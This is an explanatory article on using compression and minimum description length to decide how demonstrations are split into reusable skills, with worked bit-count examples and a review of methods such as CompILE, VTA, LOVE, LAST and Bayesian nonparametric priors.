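# Compression and minimum description length as criteria for choosing task decompositions

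## What does it mean to choose a task decomposition by compression?

A task decomposition is a division of a task into subtasks. Engineers who want a robot or program to learn from examples often start with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone or something performing a task. A long recording is hard to learn from as a whole because that exact sequence is rarely needed again, whereas its parts recur in many other tasks. Marking the parts by hand takes a lot of labour and domain knowledge, so some methods find them automatically using a criterion from information theory: they favour the division that gives the shortest encoding of the demonstrations. It remains open whether the division that compresses best is also the one the demonstrator had in mind, or only reflects regularities that happen to be in the recordings.

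For *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to film everything they did in their own kitchens with a head-mounted camera. In one recording, the person opens the fridge, takes the milk, puts it down, opens a cupboard, takes a bowl and opens a drawer, all within about fifteen seconds. Each of the five gaps between these six actions may or may not be a boundary, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide the sequence. Every action could be its own segment, or the first five could form two segments, fetching the milk and fetching the bowl, with the drawer starting something new. The whole sequence could also be a single segment called "getting breakfast ready".

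A decomposition consists of boundaries in time and a label for each segment. If the same label, such as "open a container and take something out", fits both the milk and the bowl segments, it names a skill, which is a reusable piece of behaviour that can account for segments in several demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward, a skill with its own policy (a rule for choosing actions) and its own stopping rule is called an option. A subgoal is a state the demonstrator aims to reach on the way to the final goal, such as having the milk on the counter. Two people can reach the same subgoal by quite different movements.

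The skills, run in the right order, should reproduce the demonstrations, but this requirement rules out very little. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a decomposition with one skill per time step reproduces the data perfectly. A decomposition with one skill per demonstration does too. Neither helps with making a different breakfast, because single-action skills are just the original actions, and a whole-recording skill suits only someone who wants milk, a bowl and a drawer in that order. Methods that maximise the likelihood, the probability a model gives to the recorded data, have the same problem because both extremes can reach the maximum. To separate a useful decomposition from these extremes, a criterion has to measure something besides accuracy.

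### The shortest description

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a way to choose between models by counting bits. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have generated them, and proposed choosing the model that minimizes this number. Ten years earlier, Wallace and Boulton had published an early form of the closely related minimum message length principle.

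Both rest on the idea that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, and a code that exploits this proportion needs roughly 7,200 bits.

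For task decompositions the usual form is a two-part code. Imagine a sender who first transmits a set of skills and then uses them to transmit the demonstrations D, so that a receiver can recover every action exactly:

L(D) = L(skills) + L(D | skills)

L(skills) is the model length, the length of the code that describes the skills. L(D | skills) is the message length, the length of the code that lists which skills occur and in what order. Their sum is the description length. The sender and receiver are hypothetical, and researchers compute the lengths without ever writing out the code.

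The two useless decompositions now fail for opposite reasons. With one skill per action, the skills need no description beyond the actions themselves, but the list of skills is as long as the recording. Using one skill per demonstration shortens each list to a single entry, but the skill set then contains all the data.

### Probabilities, code lengths and Bayes

To compute such lengths, we use a result from information theory that encoding an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For example, four equally likely actions a, b, c and d can be encoded as 00, 01, 10 and 11, which takes 2 bits each, matching −log₂ ¼ = 2. If a instead makes up half of all actions, b a quarter, and c and d an eighth each, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 reduce the average to 1.75 bits, because the more common actions have shorter codewords.

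Why not give every action a short word? The receiver has to know where one codeword ends and the next begins, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Once 0 stands for a, every other word must start with 1, and half of all binary strings are gone. In general a codeword of length L uses up a share 2⁻ᴸ of the strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Information theorists call this the Kraft inequality. Probabilities obey the same limit, so every probability distribution has a matching code with lengths −log₂ p, and every such code defines a distribution. If events really follow the distribution, no other code is shorter on average. The lengths need not be whole numbers, since for a long sequence the rounding adds at most one bit in total. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits.)

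There are few short strings, so a code chosen before seeing the data can greatly shorten only a small fraction of possible sequences. For example, the chance that it shortens a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. A decomposition that saves hundreds of bits compared with listing the data literally has therefore almost certainly captured a real regularity. That regularity might come from the demonstrator's plan, but it might also come from the layout of the kitchen or the reach of a human arm, and the number of bits saved can't distinguish between them.

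The correspondence between probabilities and code lengths also ties compression to Bayesian statistics. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a skill set H after one has seen the demonstrations D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

The prior P(H) is the probability of the skill set before any data. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take the negative logarithm of both sides:

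−log P(H | D) = −log P(D | H) − log P(H) + log P(D)

The last term is the same for every skill set, so it does not affect the comparison. The most probable skill set is therefore the one that minimises −log P(D | H) − log P(H). Read as code lengths, these two terms are the message length and the model length. Choosing how many bits it takes to encode each skill thus also sets the skills' prior probabilities. If each action in a skill takes 2 bits to encode, adding one action cuts the skill's prior probability to a quarter.

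MDL is broader than this one method, though. A Bayesian can average over a model's parameters instead of picking the best values. The negative logarithm of the resulting marginal likelihood is also a description length, but it has no separate part for the parameters. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) treats this as one code among several. Another, the normalised maximum likelihood code, is designed to do as well as possible in the worst case and generally needs no prior. A Bayesian prior expresses a degree of belief, whereas in MDL, as Grünwald explains, a prior is a tool for finding short codes, and nobody has to believe that any of the candidate models is true.

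Settling on a single answer can also make predictions worse. Vitányi and Li imagine a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3, with probability 2/3, or 2/3, with probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis alone gives a 1/3 chance of heads on the next toss, but averaging over both hypotheses gives a better forecast of 4/9. A method that returns only the best decomposition similarly discards others that are nearly as good.

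### Eight demonstrations and three codes

In a small example, there are four actions, a, b, c and d, each encoded in 2 bits. The demonstrator has two skills, X = abcd and Y = dcba, and every demonstration consists of three skills in a row. The data are the eight possible sequences, from XXX to YYY, for a total of 96 actions. XXY, for instance, is recorded as abcdabcddcba. The example leaves out the bits needed to state lengths (how many skills there are, how long each one is, where a demonstration ends).

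| Code | Model length | Message length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by action | 0 | 96 × 2 = 192 | 192 bits |
| One skill per demonstration | 8 × 12 × 2 = 192 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 216 bits |
| Two shared skills, X and Y | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 | 24 × 1 = 24 | 40 bits |

With one skill per demonstration, the skill set is a copy of the data, and the sender also needs 3 bits per demonstration to identify one of eight entries, so the message is longer than with no skills at all. With X and Y, the sender spells out only eight actions, and each of the 24 uses takes one bit.

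The saving comes from reuse. Storing X takes 8 bits, and each use takes 1 bit instead of the 8 needed for the literal actions, so X shortens the description from its second use onwards. Splitting the skills into smaller ones makes the description longer. The half-skills ab, cd, dc and ba also take 16 bits to store, but each demonstration then needs six of them at 2 bits each, which brings the total to 112 bits.

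Without the model length, action-by-action coding still needs 192 bits, but one skill per demonstration and two shared skills tie at 24. They tie because picking one of eight sequences takes as much information as making three independent choices between X and Y. If the demonstrator had performed only XXX and YYY, four times each, two whole-demonstration skills would need an 8-bit message, while X and Y would still need 24. Including the model length would still favour X and Y, by 40 bits to 56, but with more than sixteen such demonstrations it would favour the whole-demonstration skills. Message length alone therefore penalises needlessly short skills but not needlessly long ones. Some methods, including the neural method of Jiang and colleagues, minimise only message length.

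*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the neglected bits in its count, as part of a system that rewards language-model agents for solving tasks with reusable patterns of action. Each phrase in its dictionary takes the bits for its actions plus log₂ of the maximum phrase length. Every single action stays in the dictionary as a phrase of its own, and each use of a phrase takes log₂ of the dictionary's size. With a maximum length of twelve, the example takes about 214 bits action by action, 272 with one skill per demonstration and 108 with X and Y. The ranking is the same as before, but the margin is smaller. Without the dictionary's bits, however, the tie breaks in favor of the wrong skills, because the message takes about 29 bits with whole-demonstration skills and 62 with X and Y.

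Xu and colleagues also prove that at the opposite extreme, where the dictionary holds only single actions, a penalty on the number of phrases in a demonstration becomes a penalty on its length, because each step is its own phrase. Two demonstrations of equal length then score the same, even if one consists of familiar routines and the other of one-off moves.

The totals depend on what the code can express. In the example, Y is X backwards, and the eight demonstrations run through every order of X and Y exactly once. A short loop in a programming language could print them all, and the 24-bit message would no longer be needed. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which Grünwald regards as the main weakness of simple two-part codes. In theory, one can measure everything by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it,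 which varies between general-purpose languages by no more than a constant. But no program can compute that length for all data, and in small samples the constant may decide the outcome. Practical methods use a more limited code. A decomposition is therefore the most compressible only under a particular code, and changing the code may change where the task is cut.

The idea itself is three decades old in reinforcement learning. In 1995 Thrun and Schwartz, in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, described an algorithm called SKILLS that searches for partial policies which several tasks can share. It minimises

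E = performance loss + η × description length

where the description length is the number of bytes it takes to write down the actions for all tasks, and η sets the exchange rate between bytes and performance. They tried it in a grid of three connected rooms, with four tasks that each ran from one corner to the opposite one. Given two skills, the algorithm found one that leads to the right-hand door and one that leads to the left-hand door, and each served two tasks. Beyond the door the best routes of the two tasks part, so a longer shared skill would have cost more in performance than it saved in bytes.

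SKILLS compressed policies that the program was still learning, without a demonstrator, and Thrun and Schwartz set the number of skills by hand. Later work used stored experience. For example, *Minimum Description Length Skills for Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a "code book" of skills extracted from a large dataset, and uses description length to balance the number of skills against their complexity.

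### Three standards for a correct decomposition

MDL does not test whether a decomposition is correct. In Rissanen's view, as Grünwald presents it, a model is a language for describing useful properties of data, and it is a mistake to search for a true model behind the data. Judging whether a method found the right subtasks requires a standard from outside MDL, and researchers use three.

With planted structure, the boundaries are known because the experimenter's program built the data from known parts, as the eight demonstrations above were built from X and Y. Jiang and colleagues, for example, string together fixed patterns of coloured video frames. A method that finds the planted boundaries can recover reusable parts when the data consist of such parts and the code suits them. Grünwald says MDL in general should pass the same kind of test, which he calls a sanity check. If one of the candidate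 models produced the data, a sound procedure should find that model given enough data. A method that fails this test deserves little trust. But the experimenter planted parts that repeat, and the method exploits repetition, so passing is only weak evidence that the method would work on demonstrators whose plans do not take that form.

Annotated labels are the boundaries and names that people or a rule have assigned to recorded behaviour. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) use recordings of a pretrained neural network playing Minecraft and a planning algorithm playing Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game in the same style. A program labels the recordings using changes in the player's inventory and logged interactions with objects. The researchers state that by "ground truth" they mean annotations derived from domain knowledge, which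 they do not claim are universally true. They prepared two sets of labels for the Minecraft recordings, one with 44 skills and one with 14 broader categories, so the subtasks differ even within one study.

Agreement with labels of this kind shows that a method places its boundaries where an informed observer would, which is useful to someone who wants a readable library of skills. It is evidence about the player's intentions only to the extent that the labeling rule matches the player's plan. Wood arriving in the inventory probably does complete a subtask, but a failed search for food doesn't change the inventory, even though the search was surely part of the plan.

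The demonstrator's own report comes closest to the intended structure, meaning the subtasks and subgoals by which the demonstrator organised the behaviour. Damen and colleagues had 32 participants watch and narrate their own kitchen videos. They reasoned that the people who performed the actions were best qualified to name them, and they describe the result as "reflecting true intention". The participants produced 39,596 short narrations, an average of one for every 4.9 seconds of video.

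Participants chose which actions to mention, and they mentioned opening things more often than closing them. Damen and colleagues attribute this to the narrator's attention having moved on to the next goal. The spoken descriptions also lagged behind the actions, so paid annotators who had not been in the kitchen set the final start and end times. The instructions called for pairs of verb and object, such as "wash carrot", and participants added one sentence on the overall goal of each recording. The narrations therefore describe single actions and whole recordings, but rarely the level in between, where "fetch the milk" would be a subgoal.

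Agreement with such reports would still be the most direct evidence that a compressed decomposition follows the demonstrator's plan. The evidence would be stronger if the demonstrator had stated the plan beforehand, because people watching a video of their own hands may describe what is on the screen rather than what they meant to do. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the method may have missed the plan or the narrator may have left part of it out.

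## How do neural models learn skills by shortening the code?

The skills X and Y in the earlier example were fixed strings of actions. A person fetching milk takes different steps depending on where they are and where the milk is, so a dictionary of fixed strings would need an entry for every route. Neural models instead store a skill as a policy, which picks each action based on the current state. A single skill, "go to the fridge", can then account for many different recordings. But nobody can measure the length of such a skill by listing its actions, and the models described below either leave that length out or replace it with a cruder measure.

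### Hidden choices behind a demonstration

These models treat a demonstration as the visible result of choices that the recording leaves out. Statisticians call such unrecorded quantities latent variables. At each time step t, the model assumes the following:

1. A boundary variable mₜ takes the value 1 if a new segment starts and 0 if the old one continues.
2. If mₜ = 1, the model draws a new skill label zₜ. If mₜ = 0, it copies the previous label.
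3. A skill policy π(a | x, z) picks the action a, given the state x and the label z.

A demonstration of only 20 steps, with ten skills to choose from, has about 6 × 10²⁰ possible decompositions, too many to try one by one. A second neural network, the encoder, therefore takes in the whole demonstration and outputs probabilities for the boundaries and labels. Training adjusts the encoder and the skill policy together to raise a quantity called the evidence lower bound, the right-hand side of

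log P(a | x) ≥ E_q[log P(a | x, z, m)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The left-hand side is the log-probability of the recorded actions given the states, summed over all possible decompositions. On the right, q is the encoder's distribution over decompositions, E_q is an average over that distribution, and p is the prior, the model's distribution before it is given the demonstration. The first term measures how well the skill policy reproduces the actions once the labels are known. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. If the prior gives two skills X and Y equal probability, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (one bit) when the encoder assigns all its probability to X, and zero when it gives X and Y even odds.

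Neural networks learn through small adjustments, which are not possible with all-or-nothing choices such as boundaries and labels. During training, most of these models therefore replace each choice with a blend of the options, and a setting called the temperature controls how close the blend comes to a single option.

With its sign reversed, the bound is already a code length, the number of nats needed to specify the labels plus the number needed to specify the actions given the labels. *Minimum Description Length Skills for Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper with the "code book" of skills, made this link for skill learning. Jiang and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that maximising likelihood in this way is itself a form of compression. They add that its code encodes the latent variables at every time step, which in general isn't the shortest code. Naming X once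 takes one bit, but naming it again at each of its four steps would take four. The paper's skills are also open-loop, so they play out a sequence of actions without reacting to the state. Its contribution is thus mostly the code-book view. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) state in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* that the 2021 paper's objective is equivalent to an ordinary evidence lower bound with different assumptions about how the data arise.

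Even if the bound is a code length, maximising it can produce an efficient code with useless skills. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a latent variable with as many dimensions as the data. The model can pass the data straight through, so the coding scheme remains efficient but nothing pushes the model to find reusable structure. Whether good skills emerge depends on the prior, and the priors in the first models of this kind contained a good deal of human knowledge.

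### Models with limits set by hand

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that processes a demonstration one segment at a time. The encoder estimates where the first segment ends and summarises that segment in a label. It then masks that segment and repeats the process on the rest. The skill policy has to reproduce each segment from its label alone.

The user chooses the number of repetitions, M. In their tests, Kipf and colleagues set it to the true number of subtasks, three or five, which they call weak supervision. The prior also penalizes segments much shorter or longer than a typical length, λ. They chose this prior partly to avoid the two useless decompositions, one skill per action and one skill per demonstration. So in CompILE a person, rather than the data, determines roughly how coarse the decomposition will be.

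Even with this help, the results were mixed. In one test, a simulated two-jointed arm had to touch three coloured spheres in a given order. CompILE's boundary F1 was 0.74, against 0.39 for a baseline that placed boundaries wherever the next action was hard to predict. Allowing boundaries to be off by one step raised CompILE's score to 0.79. When the researchers also supplied the skill labels during training, F1 rose to almost 1. The architecture could therefore represent the right boundaries, but the objective didn't reliably lead to them.

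In a second test, an agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and objects. CompILE reliably found the boundaries between subtasks when each subtask was to pick up an object. The boundaries could be ambiguous when the subtask was only to visit an object, because the agent sometimes walked over one object on its way to another, and the recording doesn't show which visits were part of the task.

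Kim, Ahn and Bengio (2019), in *Variational Temporal Abstraction*, dropped the fixed number of segments. Their model, VTA, has a boundary variable at every time step and the copying rule described above, and it predicts video frames instead of actions. It still has a maximum number of segments, after which the probability of another boundary is zero, and a maximum segment length, at which a boundary is certain.

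Kim and colleagues tested VTA on 20-frame videos of two balls that change colour whenever they hit a wall. They limited it to five segments per video and ten frames per segment. VTA placed boundaries where a ball bounced or changed colour. Without the limits, it failed to divide the videos properly and became an ordinary model with no segments. In a second experiment, on a million frames from a walk through a 3D maze, VTA and such an ordinary model reached about the same evidence lower bound. The bound therefore barely depended on whether the sequence was divided into segments, so VTA needed the limits to learn to divide it.

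### A price on naming skills

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues adapted VTA by adding actions and replacing both limits with an explicit penalty on the sequence of skills. They named the method LOVE, for Learning Options Via comprEssion.

Suppose a receiver already has the skill policy and the stopping rule, and can observe the states. To recover the actions, the receiver only needs to know which skill starts at each boundary. Naming skill z takes −log p(z), and the cheapest choice of p is the frequency with which the demonstrations actually use each skill. The average cost of one name is then the entropy of skill use, H(z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), and the expected message length for a demonstration is

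code length = n × H(z)

where n is the average number of skills per demonstration. Longer skills reduce n, and relying on a few common skills reduces H. For X and Y, n is 3 and H is one bit, which gives the 3 bits per demonstration found earlier.

On its own this quantity has a trivial minimum. A model that used the same skill everywhere would have an entropy of zero and send nothing, but it would reproduce the actions badly. LOVE therefore minimises the code length only among models that explain the data well enough:

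minimise n × H(z), subject to −(evidence lower bound) ≤ C

In practice, a weight λ on the code length enforces the constraint. In the grid world, for example, λ rises slightly after each training step when the model reproduces the actions well enough, and falls slightly when it doesn't. For these experiments, Jiang and colleagues also removed the Kullback–Leibler term, because it often kept the model from reproducing the actions properly. This left the penalty on the code length of skill names as the only term that explicitly favoured a simple decomposition.

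Single-action skills score badly under this objective, but training can still get stuck on them. To avoid this, the researchers required each skill to last at least three steps during training and lifted the requirement afterwards. They consider this a much weaker assumption than knowing the number of segments, because useful skills almost always last longer than one action.

### What stops one skill per demonstration?

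The code length in LOVE is only the message length, which does not penalise skills that are too long, as the earlier example showed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the model length because the complexity of a neural network is difficult to measure. They instead cite research suggesting that neural network training favours simple solutions even when the training objective does not explicitly reward simplicity.

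That tendency may help, but the limit on skill labels has a clearer effect. In both the colour and the grid-world tests, the model had only ten labels. The simplest colour dataset has three patterns (three yellow frames, three blue frames or three green frames), and each sequence strings six patterns together, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences. If each label had to stand for a whole sequence, ten labels could identify only ten sequences, and the model would violate the constraint on reproducing the data. With 729 labels, whole sequences and single patterns would tie, as they did for X and Y.

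Similarly, a demonstrator in the grid world can collect three of six objects in 120 different orders, again far more than ten labels can distinguish. The cap on labels and the demand for accuracy thus together substitute for the missing model length, but only crudely, because the first ten skills carry no penalty and an eleventh is impossible. If a dataset contained only eight distinct routines, the formula would allow LOVE to give each routine its own label. If the parts of those routines also tended to occur together, the formula would even favor this, as it would with many repetitions of XXX and YYY.

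### Colours and objects

The colour sequences have the simplest kind of planted structure. Yellow and blue patterns each occur with probability 0.4 and green ones with probability 0.2, so naming a pattern takes just over 1.05 nats on average, and the best possible code for a sequence of six takes 6.32 nats. Over five runs, LOVE averaged 6.34 nats and VTA averaged 7.58. Both fitted the data about equally well, but boundary F1 was 0.91 for LOVE and 0.82 for VTA. On a harder version, in which yellow turned purple after certain patterns, boundary F1 was 0.90 for LOVE and 0.83 for VTA.

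LOVE's average is close to the optimum, but individual runs strayed from it, with a standard deviation of 0.75 nats. Some fell below the optimum, which is possible only if the model leaves something out. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a rare failure in which the penalty has too much weight and the model reproduces the frames imperfectly. Fewer nats therefore don't reliably indicate a better decomposition unless the reconstructions are equally good. In a follow-up test, the researchers let the algorithm adjust the weight automatically, allowing a slightly worse fit than it achieved without compression, and F1 rose to 0.99 on both datasets.

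LOVE also missed more boundaries than it falsely added, with a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.99. This may be because two identical patterns follow each other about a third of the time. The recording then shows six frames of one colour, with only the regular pattern length of three frames to mark the boundary.

For the grid world, Jiang and colleagues built their own version of the *CompILE* environment and generated 2,000 demonstrations with a search algorithm that finds short routes. The agent picked up three objects in a required order, but the demonstrations did not include the list of objects. The planted boundaries fall after each pick-up. The researchers compared LOVE with VTA and with DDO (discovery of deep options), another method that maximises likelihood.

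| Method | Boundary F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| VTA | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| VTA, at least three steps per skill | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DDO | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| DDO, at least three steps per skill | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

DDO achieved perfect recall only because it put a boundary after every action. Its precision was 0.19, meaning that only about one action in five ended a subtask. Requiring at least three steps per skill ruled out this solution but did not lead to the correct one. All the methods reproduced the demonstrations well, which confirms that likelihood alone did not determine which decomposition to choose.

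The comparison somewhat favors LOVE. Kim and colleagues had reported that VTA needs its limits on the number and length of segments. Jiang and colleagues ran it without them, with good reason, because suitable limits are hard to know in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a compression penalty is better than no guidance, but not whether it is better than well-chosen limits. The task also favors LOVE, because every planted boundary follows a pick-up, an action that occurs nowhere else in the demonstrations.

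### Useful skills with the wrong boundaries

The skills were meant to help agents learn new tasks faster. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave a new agent the learned skills in addition to the basic actions and trained it on new lists of objects. With lists of three objects, DDO with a minimum skill length learned about as fast as LOVE, even though its boundary F1 was only 0.35. DDO's skills moved towards objects and stopped at seemingly random places. Moving towards objects was apparently enough to speed up learning, since an agent that does so finds rewards sooner than one that wanders.

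The difference appeared on lists of five objects, longer than any in the demonstrations. When the agent received a reward for every correct object, DDO needed more than eight times as many steps as LOVE. When it received a reward only for completing the list, only LOVE made progress, with a best average return of 0.7 out of 1. Results were similar in a 3D version of the task with camera images. LOVE learned from demonstrations with two objects and achieved near-perfect scores on lists of four, while DDO made slower progress and the other methods failed.

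Fast learning is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the demonstrator's subtasks. Many papers on skill discovery report mainly this kind of success, but a method can score high on short tasks even if it puts the boundaries between subtasks in the wrong places.

Boundary F1 is also incomplete because it ignores the labels. Jiang and colleagues found that each of LOVE's skills moved to an object and picked it up, as intended. But each skill picked up every kind of object about equally often, and the skills differed mainly in direction. One specialised in objects above the agent, another in objects above and to the right. Kipf and colleagues had found the same pattern in CompILE, whose labels mostly reflected location, although the task lists named object types.

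The code length offers an explanation. The environment has ten kinds of object, so naming one takes ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats if they are equally common. But only six objects are on the grid at a time, so naming the kind gives the receiver more information than it needs to pick one out. LOVE ended up using seven of its ten skills, and a choice among seven takes at most ln 7 ≈ 1.95 nats. For three objects, choosing skills takes at most 5.8 nats, while naming kinds takes 6.9. For encoding the demonstrations, "the one above" is therefore a shorter description than "the diamond", provided that it leads to the same actions.

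The program that generated these demonstrations had a list of object kinds to pick up, so a label such as "pick up the diamond" would have matched the instruction it was following. LOVE divided the task at the right moments but described the parts in other terms. Measured against the task list, compression here recovered the boundaries of the intended structure but not its content. This matters in practice because someone who wants a robot to fetch diamonds has little use for a skill that fetches whatever lies above the robot.

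### Starting from a language model's proposals

Fu and colleagues report that on harder tasks with longer demonstrations, LOVE's penalty may not prevent the model from treating a whole demonstration as one skill. One likely reason is that their LOVE baseline uses the same network structure as their own system, in which the skill policy receives a written description of the goal. If the policy receives a goal such as putting a microwaved potato in the sink, the model can use a single label for every demonstration, so capping the number of labels does not prevent the problem.

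The system LAST narrows the search beforehand. GPT-4 receives the goal and the list of actions as text, without images, and divides the demonstration into pieces of up to five actions, each with a description. In one example, an agent takes 44 actions to slice an apple, heat a slice in the microwave and put it on a table, and GPT-4 proposes 13 pieces, among them "pick up apple slice" and "navigate to microwave step 1". A latent-variable model then joins neighbouring pieces into skills. It can remove boundaries that GPT-4 proposed but cannot add new ones.

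A description-length term encourages the joining. It differs from LOVE's term in how it counts a step where the encoder's output leaves it uncertain whether a new skill has begun. In LAST, such a step adds less to the code length if the most likely next skill is the one already running, because no new skill name would have to be sent. Fu and colleagues handle the model length by setting a maximum of 100 skills, which they say stands in for the complexity of the networks. They also switch off the description-length term at the start of training, since it could otherwise push the model quickly towards one skill per demonstration.

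They tested LAST in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions in language, and in ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent sees through a camera and carries out chores. The tests let one separate the contributions of the two ingredients to some extent:

- On new BabyAI tasks without further training, LAST succeeded 43% of the time, LAST without the description-length term 40%, and LOVE 37%.
- On six long ALFRED chores, where the agents could continue to learn, LAST without GPT-4's proposals solved the shortest chore every time and failed completely at the other five.
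- Replacing GPT-4's pieces with the instructions that people had written for ALFRED made the results worse. People divided a chore into four or five parts, which were hard to combine into skills that other chores could use.

The proposals thus account for most of the improvement, and the description-length term adds a smaller amount. With the heaviest weight on description length, LAST found 4 or 5 skills and succeeded at 47% to 48% of ALFRED's short subtasks. With a tenth of that weight, it found 9 to 11 skills and reached up to 52%, and with a hundredth, it found 15 to 20 and reached 50% to 52%. The differences are small, but they do not support choosing the shortest message regardless of everything else.

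Fu and colleagues examined the segments from three training runs and found five skills that appeared in every run, such as taking an object from an open container. They did not score the boundaries against planted structure or labels. People can recognise these skills partly because GPT-4 was trained on many human descriptions of chores. When a boundary in LAST matches a person's idea of a subtask, the match may come from those descriptions, with compression only causing the boundary to be kept.

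### Switches inside a frozen network

A more recent approach uses neither a language model nor a fixed list of labels. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first trained a network only to predict the next action and observation from everything that came before. The training data were demonstrations by agents that visited coloured cells in a certain order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant", and the network never saw the agents' goals.

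The network nevertheless came to represent the subgoals. In the grid world, a linear classifier could identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activity with about 50% accuracy from the middle layers onwards, compared with 30% in earlier layers. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the first steps towards a red cell may look just like the first steps towards a green one.

The researchers then froze this network, so that further training could not change it, and added a second one, the metacontroller, which steers the first by modifying its internal activity. At each step the metacontroller proposes a new code z̃ₜ, and a gate βₜ between 0 and 1 determines how much of it to use:

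zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

When the gate is near 0, the old code stays in force, and when it is near 1, a new one replaces it. The gate plays the role of the boundary variable and the code that of the skill label. Training minimises

prediction loss for the actions + α × KL(proposed code ‖ prior)

This formula has no direct penalty for opening the gate. But while the gate is shut, the proposed code has no effect, so the metacontroller can draw it from the prior and incur no penalty. It incurs one only when a new code carries information, so switching rarely keeps the total penalty low.

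The weight α sets the relative importance of the two terms. Information theorists call the first term the distortion, which is the error that remains, and the second the rate, which here is the number of nats that the codes carry about the demonstration. Training with many values of α traces a curve of the lowest distortion for each rate. Kobayashi and colleagues drew such curves for two versions of the system, one with the frozen network and one in which the network kept learning together with the metacontroller.

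With the frozen network, the learned switches lined up with changes of subgoal over a range of α. The rate-distortion curve has a sharp corner at this solution, where a small increase in rate greatly reduces distortion. Optimizing the objective for a given α gives the point where the curve has slope −1/α, and at a corner many slopes lead to the same point, so α doesn't need to be exact. In the paper's examples, the gate is almost fully open when the subgoal changes and almost shut in between.

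When both networks learned together, the corner disappeared. For most values of α, the system switched once at the beginning and never again, so it used a single skill for each demonstration. The objective did reach its minimum, so the optimisation had not failed. With the same objective and data, the system found the planted subgoals when the underlying network was fixed, but a useless decomposition when that network could still change.

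The design of the grid-world tasks makes this less surprising. The demonstrations came from 16 tasks, each with three subgoals out of four possible ones. If the tasks are equally common, naming a whole task takes ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats, whereas naming three subgoals separately takes 3 × ln 4 ≈ 4.2. The shortest message names the whole task, and a network that is still training can learn to respond to that name. A frozen network already responds to signals for single subgoals but presumably can't learn to respond to one for a whole task. Freezing thus restricts the model much as a penalty on model length would.

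Unlike LOVE's labels, the codes in the ant environment corresponded to colours. When the researchers inserted a code for "go to blue" in the middle of a run, the ant reached the blue cell 36% of the time instead of 23%. The effect is modest, and the codes came from noisy samples.

The alignment also depends on what counts as a subgoal. The grid had eight colours, which the demonstrations always visited in fixed pairs; colour 0, for example, was always followed by colour 1. Kobayashi and colleagues defined each pair as one subgoal, and the switches fell between pairs. But the program that planned the routes worked from a list of single colours, so each colour could equally be counted as a subgoal. The metacontroller grouped the colours that always occurred together, as a compression method should. In the ant environment, each subgoal was a single colour, so this ambiguity doesn't arise, and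 the switches also lined up with the subgoals.

The evidence for the curves is fairly limited. The researchers picked one pretrained network at random, trained the metacontroller ten times for each value of α, and judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals. The metacontroller also needed unusually clean demonstrations. The pretrained network tolerated random actions in its training data, but the metacontroller compressed subgoals better the closer the demonstrations were to optimal. The researchers therefore trained it on ant movements without random variation and only the shortest routes on the grid, whereas demonstrations from people can include detours, such as opening the wrong cupboard before finding the milk.

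## How do Bayesian nonparametric models decide how many skills there are?

LOVE allows up to ten skills and LAST up to a hundred, and neither limit comes from the demonstrations. Bayesian nonparametric models replace such limits with a prior that allows an unlimited number of skills. Despite the name, these models have parameters, but the number of parameters can grow with the data. Any finite set of demonstrations uses finitely many skills, and the prior determines how much the fit must improve to justify adding another skill.

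### The Chinese restaurant process

The basic prior of this kind is the Chinese restaurant process. Its name comes from an imaginary restaurant with endless tables, where newcomers tend to join the crowded ones. Suppose the demonstrations so far contain n segments, and skill k accounts for nₖ of them. The next segment then uses

existing skill k with probability nₖ / (n + α)

a new skill with probability α / (n + α)

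The positive number α is the concentration parameter. A larger α makes new skills more likely.

For example, ten segments from a kitchen might consist of six uses of "open", three of "carry" and one of "wipe". With α = 1, the next segment is "open" with probability 6/11, "carry" with probability 3/11, "wipe" with probability 1/11 and something new with probability 1/11. Taking −log₂ of each probability turns the prior into a price list:

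| Next segment | Price with α = 1 | Price with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "open" (used 6 times) | 0.87 bits | 0.75 bits |
| "carry" (used 3 times) | 1.87 bits | 1.75 bits |
| "wipe" (used once) | 3.46 bits | 3.34 bits |
| a new skill | 3.46 bits | 6.66 bits |

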